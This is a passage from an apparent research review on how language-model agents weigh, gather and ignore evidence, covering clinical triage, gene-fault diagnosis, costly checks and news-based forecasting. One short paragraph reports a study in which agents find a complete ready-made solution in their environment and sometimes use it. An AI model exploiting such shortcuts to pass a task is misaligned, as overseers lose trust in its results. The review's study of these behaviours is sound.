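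For the four open-weight models, the researchers could read off the probability $p$ that each model gave to the correct level. They report it as surprisal:

$$S = -\ln p(\text{correct level})$$

Average surprisal rose at every step through the simulated conversations. For Qwen 3.5 27B it rose from 2.51 to 3.71, so the typical probability on the correct level fell from about 8% to 2.4%. Across the four models, that probability fell by a factor of 2 to 6. In the clinician-written conversations, surprisal ended higher than it started for three of the four models and lower for Gemma 4 E4B.

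In the simulated conversations, all four models had a surprisal above 1.61 from the start, which is worse than spreading the probability evenly over the five levels. They put most of the probability on one level and were often wrong. Gemma 4 31B agreed best with the correct labels but also had the highest surprisal, so surprisal mostly reflects how confident a model is when it errs. Surprisal rose while agreement stayed flat, which suggests that the models became more confident in roughly the same labels. They may have counted each repetition of the complaint as new evidence. Nobody has tested this, but it would be overweighting in the strict sense, because a repeated fact has a likelihood ratio of 1.

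*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on written cases. One patient had severe asthma and raised carbon dioxide in his blood. ChatGPT Health correctly called this an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. But it then noted that he could still speak in full sentences, and mostly advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

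### When the models could wait

In another test by Srirag and colleagues, at each of the five points a model could commit to a label or wait for more of the conversation. The models committed by the halfway point in 68% to 89% of the simulated conversations. Three clinicians did the same task on 50 of these conversations and tended to commit later. Their kappas were 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. On the same 50, the kappas were 0.295 for Gemma 4 31B, 0.280 for GPT-5.5, 0.215 for Claude and close to 0 for the two smallest models.

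The models' main problem is probably not that they decide too early, although they appear to. When they had to give a label at every point, the last label was no better than the first, so waiting would have helped little. As with the agent that misread the news story, prompting these models to look further would address the wrong error.

The size of the gap depends on a comparison with only three clinicians, who had two years, one year and three months of emergency experience. All three became co-authors of the paper, though they did not see the correct labels. No one recorded their judgments after only four turns, so the study cannot show how much the later turns improved their judgment.

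Their scores are also surprisingly high. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same triage level as a physician did in 53.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.42. That kappa does not appear to use quadratic weights, so it is not directly comparable, but it suggests that real triage is much less clear-cut. The simulated conversations probably contain clearer clues than real ones, since language models wrote them from records with a known level, so the gap may not be the same in a hospital. Even so, the models made worse use of these clues than people did.

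### Patients who exaggerate

*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) also tracked beliefs as symptoms arrived, but with more control over how patients talked. It divided 100 cases into five to eight symptom reports each. Another model played the patient, who reported accurately, exaggerated, played the symptoms down or insisted on a self-diagnosis. The patient's style did not affect the correct urgency, which had four levels from "routine" to "emergency".

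A vivid phrase like "worst pain ever" has a higher likelihood ratio when it comes from an accurate patient than from one who exaggerates everything. A reader should therefore infer the patient's reporting style and discount exaggerated descriptions. Samanta and colleagues tested seven open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and read the probabilities from the models' answer tokens. By the middle of the conversation, the strongest models gave the true style a probability of about 0.80, yet the error in their urgency estimates stayed roughly flat as symptoms accumulated. Writing the inferred style into the prompt reduced the error for several of the larger models, so these models had inferred useful information that they did not apply without the prompt.

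Samanta and colleagues found errors in nearly the opposite direction from those Srirag and colleagues found. Even with accurate patients, the models called between 54% and 95% of "urgent" cases emergencies, and the larger models moved "observation" cases down to "routine". Their labels went to the extremes, while the labels in Srirag and colleagues' study clustered in levels 2 and 3. The two studies used different scales and different models, and Samanta and colleagues' models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, are old. A pull towards the middle or the ends does not look like a general property of language models. In both studies, more evidence did not bring better urgency judgments.

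Samanta and colleagues also compared having models talk with the patient to having them read the same facts as plain segments. With accurate patients, conversation lowered the final probability on the correct level by 0.05 to 0.17 for five of the seven models, but had no clear effect on the two largest. Some of the gap between records and conversations in Srirag and colleagues' study may also come from the conversational form rather than the order of the evidence.

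### Details that should not matter

Zhang (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, tested whether a patient's triage level changes with details that should not determine it, such as insurance, housing and how the patient arrived. Each of the 32 details had a favorable and an unfavorable version, which Zhang placed at the start of descriptions of 220 real emergency visits. GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, assigned a triage level to each visit with no added detail, with the favorable version and with the unfavorable one.

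For about three quarters of the details, the two versions led to significantly different triage levels. This is not always a mistake, because some details are medical information, such as a discharge from hospital within the past two weeks. Arrival by ambulance may also be real evidence of severity, even though the triage rules ignore it. But Zhang found that White patients were more likely to arrive by ambulance than Black patients at the same level, so a model that relies on it would, on average, rate White patients as more urgent than equally ill Black patients.

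Other details moved the level in the same direction in both versions, which is harder to defend. Under Bayes' rule, if learning that a patient smokes makes an emergency more likely, learning that she doesn't smoke must make it less likely, because the average belief after an answer has to equal the belief before it. The model seems to have reacted to the topic regardless of the answer. This may be reasonable if nurses write down some topics only when they are worried, because the mention itself would then be informative.

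In some cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark by a relative or friend who played down the symptoms. Where two adjacent triage levels were acceptable, recommendations shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a remark and 3.3% without. The effect was not significant in cases with one correct level. A reader who weighed the evidence correctly could show much the same pattern, since weak evidence tips only close decisions. Oddly, only 21 of the 40 shifts were toward less urgency, even though reassuring remarks should make a case look less urgent.

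Race, sex and obstacles to getting care had no significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule out meaningful effects. Normal laboratory results did affect whether a crisis-line message appeared, although blood tests are not evidence about the risk of suicide. For a patient who reported thoughts of taking an overdose, the message appeared in all 16 responses when no laboratory results were given and in none of the 16 when normal results were included.

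### The multiple-choice objection

Ramaswamy and colleagues' best-known finding is that ChatGPT Health rated 51.6% of emergencies as less urgent than they were. They required the tool to answer with one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues gave the same 60 cases to six leading models in four formats in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The right-hand column covers the four cases for which D was the only correct answer.

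| Format | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original exam-style prompt, one letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, one letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The format changed the emergency figure by a factor of three. Every free answer that counted as a miss advised care within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day. Many answers were conditional, such as going to the emergency department if a blood sugar reading is high. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, two of the six models tested, then converted each free answer into a letter and often scored same-day advice as C. A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled responses as safe.

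The effect of answer format can run in either direction. In an earlier test by the same group, with its own asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. The researchers had concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew that claim after the larger replication.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, looked for the source of the effect inside three small open-weight models. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations told emergency cases from others almost perfectly while the model was reading the case, whichever format the answer would take. The classifiers were less accurate just before the model answered, and no better than chance in Qwen3-8B. Their accuracy fell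 for free answers as well as for letters, so the letter format cannot be the only cause. Free answers were 17 percentage points more accurate than letter answers in the smallest model and 7 to 10 points less accurate in the other two.

These results seriously weaken any error rate measured with a single answer format. The 51.6% figure comes from only two diagnoses, and 28 of its 33 errors involve the asthma patient, whose "correct" level the checking clinician disputed. The results weaken Srirag and colleagues' main comparison less, because those models had to answer with a single digit in both settings and still scored far better on complete records than after a whole conversation. The clinicians also had to choose one of five levels. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that forcing a letter answer helped when the input was in a patient's own words, which suggests that the required digit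 was not what made the conversations hard.

The objection is stronger against the claim that the models fail to integrate the evidence. Surprisal measures the probability of the label at the moment of answering, which is where the signal faded in the small models. A model might combine the complaint and the warning signs correctly but lose the result before answering, in which case the error would be in its choice, not its belief. Models can also do well with free answers when they receive the facts all at once. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a weighted kappa of 0.92 for ChatGPT-5.5 on patients' questions about respiratory problems. The cases and scale differ from those in the conversation study, so comparing the two scores cannot separate the effect of staging the evidence from the effect of the answer format.

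## Tasks in which agents gather their own evidence

The triage models worked from information a nurse had already gathered. An agent that chooses its own experiments, questions or tests can also fail by never collecting the evidence it needs to reach the right answer. If it reaches a wrong conclusion, it may have searched poorly, drawn the wrong inference from good evidence, or been distracted by prominent but weak evidence. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only in an artificial environment, where they know the right answer and what every skipped experiment would have shown.

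### Curing an organism without finding its fault

The gene experiments in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* use invented organisms, each with 20 genes, three external signals and three measurable traits. The genes influence each other and the traits through a network that the agent cannot see. One component is faulty, either a gene stuck at high or low activity or a signal that never switches off. The agent gets 31 experiments. In each one, it can raise, lower or block genes or switch on signals, and then it sees the three traits. It has to name the fault before it tries a cure, so it cannot infer the diagnosis from a cure that happens to work.

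Seven models each investigated 60 organisms. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 cured every organism of medium difficulty, but Opus found the fault in only 55% of them and Sonnet in only 35%. Curing is easier because a change to a gene further along the network can cancel out the fault's effects. All seven models have successors, so the exact percentages may be out of date.

Two different faults can produce the same abnormal traits. The researchers counted an experiment as discriminating if its results under the two faults differed by more than 0.10 on at least one trait, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. The result of a discriminating experiment has a likelihood ratio far from 1, while other results barely help to tell the two faults apart. Because the researchers had built the networks, they could simulate every experiment under every fault. In 53 of the 60 organisms, the available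 experiments were enough to identify the fault.

Forty-three organisms had at least one rival explanation that some experiment could rule out. In these, 24.1% of the agents' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19.2% for random choice. Agents still ran at least one discriminating experiment before giving a diagnosis in 91% of the sessions, typically followed by another 16 experiments. The diagnosis was correct in only 30% of those sessions.

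If each random experiment has a 19.2% chance of being discriminating, ten of them will include at least one about 88% of the time, so the 91% is not a sign of skill. But the 24.1% is a harsh measure of search, because an agent that doesn't know the network needs some experiments just to learn which genes affect which traits, and these count as discriminating only if they happen to separate the true fault from a rival.

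### Where the reasoning breaks down

To find out why the evidence had so little effect, the researchers took one real session per organism (43 in total, nearly all from Opus) and cut each off just before the diagnosis. They then asked all seven models questions about these records, giving less help each time.

In the easiest question, the models saw one result that distinguished between two candidate faults, along with the reading each fault predicted. Six models matched every result to the right fault, and DeepSeek V3 got 97% right. Next, the models saw the whole record, a median of 22 experiments, with the predictions for each. The researchers then withheld the predictions, and finally the two candidates as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with each model's result from its own investigation in the last column.

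| Model | Candidates and predictions given | Only candidates given | Neither given | Own investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

The models could apply likelihood ratios but could not work them out. Their accuracy fell sharply when they had to predict for themselves what each fault would do. Guessing would score 50% in the third column, because there were only two candidates and the models almost always picked one, so those scores are even worse than they look.

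The researchers limited each answer in these tests on whole records to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which may be too little room to simulate a network. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) shows that a larger limit can improve accuracy. Chu and Shen gave Qwen3.5-27B a complete table of 1,024 coded entries and asked for one of them. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly with 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 with 32,768. The gene study therefore shows where the difficulty lies but doesn't rule out that more reasoning could overcome it. It also doesn't explain why Qwen 3.5 did better with no candidates than with two.

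The same study tested weak evidence directly by showing the models results for which the two faults' predictions differed by at most 0.03, although ordinary noise often moves a reading by up to 0.05. The right answer was that the result did not settle the question, but the models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. They usually chose the fault whose prediction was closer to the reading. When the researchers had assigned a model a working hypothesis, such a result made it switch to the other fault in 5 to 13 of 43 cases. This is overweighting, but its size is unknown because the closer prediction is slightly more likely to be right and the models gave verdicts instead of probabilities.

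### Search, inference or distraction

Poor inference is the best-supported explanation for the wrong diagnoses. Opus probed every gene in every session but correctly diagnosed only 58% of the 43 organisms. Sessions in which a model ran more experiments than it usually did were no more accurate than sessions in which it ran fewer (26% versus 29%).

Poor search also matters, mainly for the weaker models. In 108 of the 420 sessions the agent never touched the faulty component, and none of those sessions ended with the right diagnosis. GPT-4o accounts for 43 of them and Opus for 3. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 9% to 37% when it read a record of someone else's experiments instead of running its own. Some of that gain may come from reading a tidy record rather than running a long session, but Opus gained nothing from the same change. Agents that pushed the faulty component both up and down were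 right 71% of the time, against 4% for those that pushed it only one way. The researchers point out that an agent may test a component more thoroughly because it already suspects that component.

The study is weakest on distraction because it does not vary how prominent a result is. When the models had the predictions, they could find the decisive experiment in a long record, so the other results did not overwhelm them. An agent could still be distracted while choosing what to do next.

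*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) fills some of this gap by testing how nine models, acting as search agents, respond to changes in the order of search results, a form of salience by position. Changing the order shifted their behaviour by 8 to 46 percentage points. When the same models received all of the evidence at once, the order mattered by at most 1 point for eight of them. Prominence therefore seems to act mostly through what an agent chooses to read, an effect that would be missed in a test where agents are given the evidence. A hypothesis planted in advance also influenced the agents, but the size of the effect varied widely. It shifted GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 points and Claude Opus 5 by about 2 points in the other direction.

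Agents can also find decisive evidence and not use it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) studied agents whose environments contained a complete solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents found the solution in 79% to 81% of runs and used it in 37% to 50%. In another environment, agents read in over 90% of attempts that a command returned the full solution, but used it in fewer than 7%. Some of this may be good behaviour, since an agent trained against cheating should be wary of a ready-made answer, but Engländer treats it as a lack of curiosity about the unexpected.

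Making evidence easier to see is sometimes enough to increase its influence on an agent. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), swapping the sources' track records of reliability changed Qwen3.5-27B's answers by 1 percentage point. After the prompt restated the same facts explicitly, the swap changed them by 25.6 points. The small initial effect resembles the neglect of credibility that Griffin and Tversky saw in people.

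### Beliefs that move too far

Evidence had too little influence in the gene experiments but too much in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, as noted earlier. The five models searched seven datasets of real measurements for the best protein, reaction or catalyst. The researchers compared how much the models' beliefs moved with how much their uncertainty fell, as Augenblick and colleagues did with betting prices. The beliefs moved too much in every condition.

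They also regressed each change in belief on the belief before it. For a Bayesian the slope is zero, since she can't predict which way the next result will move her belief. The slope was negative, so strong beliefs tended to weaken when new data arrived. Random errors in measuring beliefs also produce a negative slope, because a reading that is too high by chance tends to be lower the next time. The researchers corrected for this, and the overreaction remained, which rules out entrenchment in prior beliefs. The measure of belief was indirect, because another model extracted the stated beliefs from the written reasoning.

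The models chose next experiments close to those already in the conversation, closer than nearly all the statistical methods did. Their written reasoning mentioned exploring in 92% of cases, but stronger stated intentions to explore did not lead to rarer or more novel choices. When the researchers removed the earlier results from the conversation, the models explored again. Here a result draws attention just by being in the conversation, which is one form of salience.

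The two studies seem to disagree, but they set agents different tasks. The biochemical agents pursued high measured yields, which a model can read directly. To interpret a gene experiment, a model must first work out what result each possible fault would have produced. One interpretation of both findings is that models respond too strongly to the observed result and too weakly to what it implies. No experiment has yet tested that idea on a single task.

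### Questions that only sound important

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can recognize good questions, meaning those whose answers could change the decision. In each of their 43 tasks, an agent must plan deliveries, staff rosters or the like from incomplete records, and can put specific questions to an operator who has the missing facts. In one task, the records list an 11:40 return deadline for vehicle 1, but today it must be back by 10:00, which changes the best route. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. The researchers call a fact like vehicle 2's deadline a twin.

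Optimisation software measures how much each fact matters. Let $\ell$ be the loss of a plan $x$, running from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for a plan that cannot work. The cost of not knowing a fact is

$$\Delta = \min_{x}\,\max\{\ell(x;\text{fact false}),\ \ell(x;\text{fact true})\}$$

$\Delta$ is the loss of the safest plan in its worse case. For a twin, $\Delta$ is zero because one plan is best in both cases. A fact can lower the achievable profit and still have a $\Delta$ of zero. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowered the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but did not change the best recipe, so asking about the price could not help.

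Four models acted as the planner: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.3 Flash and GPT-6.1 Sol. GLM asked almost no questions. The other three learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins. This difference disappeared on larger problems, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and learned only 37% of the useful facts. Across all tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's average loss on the first plan was 0.60, compared with 0.03 when it had every fact from the start, so missing information caused far more of the loss than weak planning did.

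Because a twin has the same form as its useful partner, the two facts sound alike but differ in value. An agent that asks about both equally often is responding to how they sound. However, asking about a twin is often harmless, because the operator is limited to 15 messages but faces no other penalty for asking questions. The measure also ignores probability. A fact could have a large $\Delta$ but be so unlikely that a sensible planner wouldn't ask about it.

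An agent should stop asking questions when no missing fact could change its conclusion. *When to Stop Asking* (2026) found that on medical questions, models tend to decide when to stop by how much relevant information they already have, which is easier to see but a poor guide. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) shows a possible consequence in 105 clinical cases where a Qwen model could ask for more information. Targeted information made the model more willing to decide than random information did, but its decisions were about equally accurate. It committed to a decision 68% of the time after targeted information and 57% after random information, with accuracy of 65% and 67% respectively. The sample is small and covers only one model.

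### Paying for a check that cannot help

Agents bought too much evidence in the main experiment that put a price on it, although agents that undervalue costly evidence should buy too little. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) had seven models work with unreliable partners for three rounds in each of 324 scenarios. The prompt gave the partners' failure rate and the costs of tests, backups and mistakes, so the researchers could calculate the cheapest course of action at every point.

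In 74 scenarios, the agent could pay to test one of two partners before work began. Testing was worth the price in 42 of them but not in the other 32. Across the seven models, agents bought 108 of the 224 tests that they should have skipped. Claude Sonnet 5 bought 29 of its 32, and Gemini 3.8 Flash bought 26. In 61 of the 108 cases, the test was worthless because no result could have improved a later decision. In one scenario, six of the seven models bought a test that cost 0.30 and lowered the expected cost of later mistakes by 0.046.

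The reverse error was rarer. Claude Haiku 4.5 skipped 8 of the 42 worthwhile tests and Qwen3.8 27B skipped 5. GPT-5.6 Sol made hardly any errors, choosing the best action in all three rounds in 97% of the 324 scenarios.

The models were much worse at noticing evidence that arises from ordinary work. For example, an agent can reserve the routes that two advisers suggest, at an expected immediate cost of 1.837, or rely on one adviser at 1.860. Reserving both shows only whether at least one route worked, while relying on one adviser shows whether that adviser was right, which helps in later rounds. Reserving both therefore saves 0.023 immediately but raises the total cost over three rounds by about 0.60, from 8.681 to 9.282. In 15 scenarios with this structure, Sonnet 5 took the immediate saving 14 times, Haiku 15 times and GPT-5.6 Sol never.

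Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the same information came from a paid audit. Sonnet chose correctly in all seven audit versions and in none of the ordinary ones. The audit was labelled as a check, whereas in the ordinary version the agent had to work out that dividing the work in a certain way would reveal the information. It is unclear whether the label or the extra reasoning made the difference, because the two versions also differed in when feedback arrived and which actions were available.

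Wrong beliefs explained only part of the problem. In 24 further scenarios, the researchers supplied the exact probabilities for the partners' reliability. GPT-6 Luna then corrected four of its six errors but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones.

### How much evidence agents buy elsewhere

Other experiments in which gathering evidence has a cost do not show a consistent tendency to gather too much or too little. In *Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026), a language model choosing which tools to acquire got everything it needed in only 31% to 39% of tasks. In one setting, its payoff was 0.024, compared with 0.400 for a separate stopping rule that used the same relevance scores. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) used a game in which the player pays to uncover cells of a table before choosing an option. GPT-3.5 Turbo uncovered few cells, GPT-4o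 Mini uncovered many at high cost, and six other models uncovered about as many as people did.

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) found equally large differences between current models. Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence before acting in 96% of runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%. All four inspected more often when the possible harm was more severe. That is the right direction, because checking is more useful when a mistake would do more harm.

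People also gather too little information in some tasks and too much in others. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), human evaluators could buy signals about a job candidate for 5 cents each. They bought 2.3 on average, although in about half of the cases the next signal was worth more than 50 cents. Subjects in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026) acquired too much information when its cost was high. Both results could occur because people respond too little to the cost of information.

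Small models can get the arithmetic right if they know the probabilities. In a test from *Calibrate-Then-Act*, one of several boxes holds a prize, and each check of a box multiplies the final reward by a number below 1, such as 0.9. The best policy is to guess as soon as one box has a probability above that number, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B could follow this policy with reasoning mode on. In question answering, an agent deciding whether to look something up needs to know how likely its own answer is to be right. The stated confidence on a set of obscure factual questions was off by an average of 62 percentage points before the researchers corrected it. An agent with such inaccurate confidence will search at the wrong times even if it perfectly weighs the benefit of searching against the reward it loses.

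### A free weak signal next to a better one with a price

In the venture example, an agent can stop after reading a free, weakly predictive news story or pay for a more predictive audit. Few experiments test exactly this choice. None of the studies above gives agents both a free and a paid signal with known likelihood ratios while also varying how vivid the free one is.

Chu and Huang come closest to testing this, with scenarios in which the agent has feedback from earlier work and decides whether to buy an audit. In the seven audit scenarios described above, buying was the best choice. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Sonnet bought the audit all seven times, and GPT-6 Luna bought it five times. The investor who reads the story and skips the audit does the opposite. But the free feedback was a plain report of success or failure, with nothing to make it more attractive than the audit.

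Sources also have different prices in *The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025), which simulates medical diagnoses where an agent can question the patient, order tests or consult documents. Its method picks the action with the largest expected information gain after subtracting the action's cost. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) describes another diagnostic system, in which one role proposes tests that could refute the leading diagnosis and another controls spending. Both papers test added components, so they reveal little about which evidence a model prefers without them.

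### When it is better not to look

An unnecessary test usually costs only its fee, but *Seen Is Set in Stone* describes worlds in which gathering evidence can ruin the agent's plan. In one of its 60 stories, a dragon dance fails unless someone loads the dragon's head onto a van, which happens 3 times in 10. The agent may travel back in time once and load the head itself. It may also read records first, including a photo taken after the van left, but it cannot change anything it has already read. The photo shows the head still on its stand 70% of the time, and the agent can then no longer load it. The agent can succeed every time if it skips the photo, but looking at it lowers the chance to 30%.

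Because each world is small, a program can calculate the best possible chance of success at every step. It scores an agent's action by how much the action lowers that chance. The table shows results for the 30 worlds that contain a record the agent should not read. In the first column, a different rule makes reading the record harmless.

| Model | Reads the record when harmless | Reads it when harmful | Success when harmful |
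|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 36% | 4% | 89% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 43% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 48% | 39% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 72% | 45% |
| Best policy | any | 0% | 91% |

Sonnet is a larger model than Haiku, but it read harmful records more often. The models understood the rule. After reading a harmful record, Haiku and Luna almost never attempted the change it had blocked, and when Sonnet tried a blocked change, it usually noted that the change would fail. The models also did not read too much in general, because most of them read the record in worlds where it was essential.

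In one story, Haiku came close to the correct decision. It worked out that acting without reading the record would succeed 60% of the time. It also noted that one result of reading would block the only useful change, and that result was likely enough to cut its chances to 30%. But it never compared the two numbers, and it read the record. Most of these errors disappeared in every model except GPT-4o mini when each record carried a short reminder that reading it could rule out some changes. The models could work out the consequences of reading, but often did so only when reminded. The stories are artificial, and few real records become dangerous once someone reads them. The rates also changed when the researchers reworded the rule.

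### Values a model encodes but does not use

Haiku wrote down the number it needed but did not use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for a similar gap between having information and using it, one that would not show in the text. They tested two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B, all open-weight, in a small maze and a simulated web shop. In the maze, the agent sees only the neighbouring squares. In the shop, it searches for products and clicks on them to find one that fits a request.

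The researchers worked out how good each available action was. For the maze, they counted the steps left to the goal on the part of the map the agent had seen. For the shop, they had the model continue from each click 40 times and averaged the outcomes. They then trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's internal activations which action was better, and compared the classifier's predictions with the model's choices.

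| | Maze | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right, model wrong | 34% to 58% | 40% to 44% |
| Model right, classifier wrong | 0.1% to 2% | 8% to 13% |

The classifier found the best move in the maze in at least about 98% of situations, while the models chose it in 41% to 64%. The classifier also did well where a simple rule based on straight-line distance failed, such as when the agent had to go around an obstacle. In the shop, the models chose the better option about half the time.

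A trained classifier may do some of the calculation itself, so its success does not prove that the model has worked out the value of an action. The researchers therefore changed the model's activations to test whether its choices would change too. Pushing the activations in the direction the classifier used had weak and inconsistent effects. A different change, modelled on how activations naturally vary between better and worse actions, worked more reliably and raised the larger Qwen model's average reward in the shop from 0.358 to 0.452. This suggests that some of the information can affect the model's choices but normally influences them too little.

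These models are small by current standards, and the values concern moves and clicks. None of these experiments tested whether a model also encodes how much a further piece of evidence is worth but fails to act on that value.

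## Forecasts made from retrieved news

A forecasting agent also gathers its own evidence, but from news articles instead of experiments, and it estimates the probability of a future event. Researchers cannot check each step as they could with the invented organisms, but they can wait for the outcomes and compute a Brier score. This is the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25.

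### From a question to a probability

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, used a common forecasting design. The system receives a yes-or-no question, a date and the rules for deciding the answer. The model writes five search queries, which the system uses to fetch 20 news articles from the 60 days before that date. The model then rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6, keeps up to ten that score at least 4, and summarizes them in bullet points. It reasons about the question and gives a probability five times, and the system reports the median.

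Agents follow a looser version of this procedure. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, most of them alternate between reasoning and searching while the results accumulate in the conversation. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* that the agent discusses the points on each side in prose and then states a probability without calculating it from the evidence.

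Neither procedure requires the model to estimate how often events of this kind happen, and the articles seldom give that rate. Reporters write about talks that may end in a deal and bills that may become law. Such stories appear before deals that go through and before many that collapse, so their likelihood ratio may be only a little above 1. The base rate is less vivid and harder to find, since outlets rarely report that most deals of a certain kind fall through. It is often a better predictor, because most events in forecasting questions do not happen. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's 500 questions from four forecasting sites resolved as "yes".

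### Small models that got worse by reading

Lu and Zhang ran two open-weight models on these questions, with and without genuine news.

| Model | Brier score without news | Brier score with news | Mean forecast without news | Mean forecast with news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.159 | 0.250 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Hermes 3 8B | 0.192 | 0.226 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

With news, the Qwen model did no better than answering 50% to every question. Always answering 15% would have scored 0.127, and the market prices on the same dates scored 0.074.

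The averages show what went wrong. Any Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = (\text{mean forecast} - \text{share that came true})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

For the Qwen model, the first part rose from 0.18², about 0.03, to 0.34², about 0.12, which accounts for roughly nine tenths of the increase in error. The news did contain some information, because the model became slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to those that didn't. But the model also raised its forecasts for both.

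A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule should not expect news to raise or lower her average belief. The Qwen model's average forecast was already too high, and reading the news raised it further. Going from the true base rate of 15% to 49% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5.4. That is nearly as strong as the passed audit in the venture example, and ordinary coverage of events that mostly did not happen cannot be that strong.

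The mean forecast also rose with the number of articles, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five. Some of that rise may be justified, since the questions with no articles probably differ from those with several, and an event that draws more coverage may be more likely to happen. Still, Lu and Zhang suspect that the model treats any article on the topic as strong evidence. The model was also badly wrong on questions where real news coverage suggested the wrong outcome, such as reports of an apology letter from Zelensky to Trump. A prompt that stressed base rates recovered some of the lost accuracy, as did forecasting from each article separately, but both versions still did worse than the model with no news.

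Another study of small models found the opposite error, underreaction to news. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, paired questions from the forecasting site Metaculus with 1,613 news items and tested models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction, but much less than those of the site's human forecasters. Part of this gap arises because the study measured the human change from the day the question opened to the day of the news item. People could react to everything published in that time, while the model saw only one item. Small models may well react too little to one news item and too much to several, but neither study tested both.

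### The name of the publisher

A report from an established news agency should move a forecast further than the same report on an unknown site, because it is less likely to be false. Lu and Zhang prepared articles for a test and attached different publisher names to identical copies. The articles moved the Qwen model's forecasts by an average of 0.215 under a major news agency's name, 0.214 under the name of an outlet that appears often in the news collection, and 0.212 under an obscure site's name. The model's reasoning never took the publisher into account.

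This is what Griffin and Tversky would call neglect of weight, and it resembles the result in which Qwen3.5-27B hardly responded to its sources' track records until the prompt restated them. The system's design may contribute here, because the model forecasts from bullet-point summaries. If a summary leaves out the publisher, the model can't consider the source when it gives its probability. That problem is easier to fix than a model that sees the publisher's name and ignores it.

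### Questions on which news helps or hurts

Leading models from 2025 also had trouble with news. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites earlier work in which they were overconfident on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi and mostly scored worse than the base rate.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested how news affects the accuracy of models' forecasts. It put 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, 25 in each of six categories, to GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered each question once from memory and once with up to ten news snippets published before the question was created. The table shows accuracy averaged across the four models.

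| Category | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |

Overall accuracy went from 64% without news to 62% with it, so the news did not help on average. With only 25 questions per category, the figures in individual rows are imprecise. GPT-5 was at least as accurate with news as without it in all six categories, while the other three models were less accurate with news overall.

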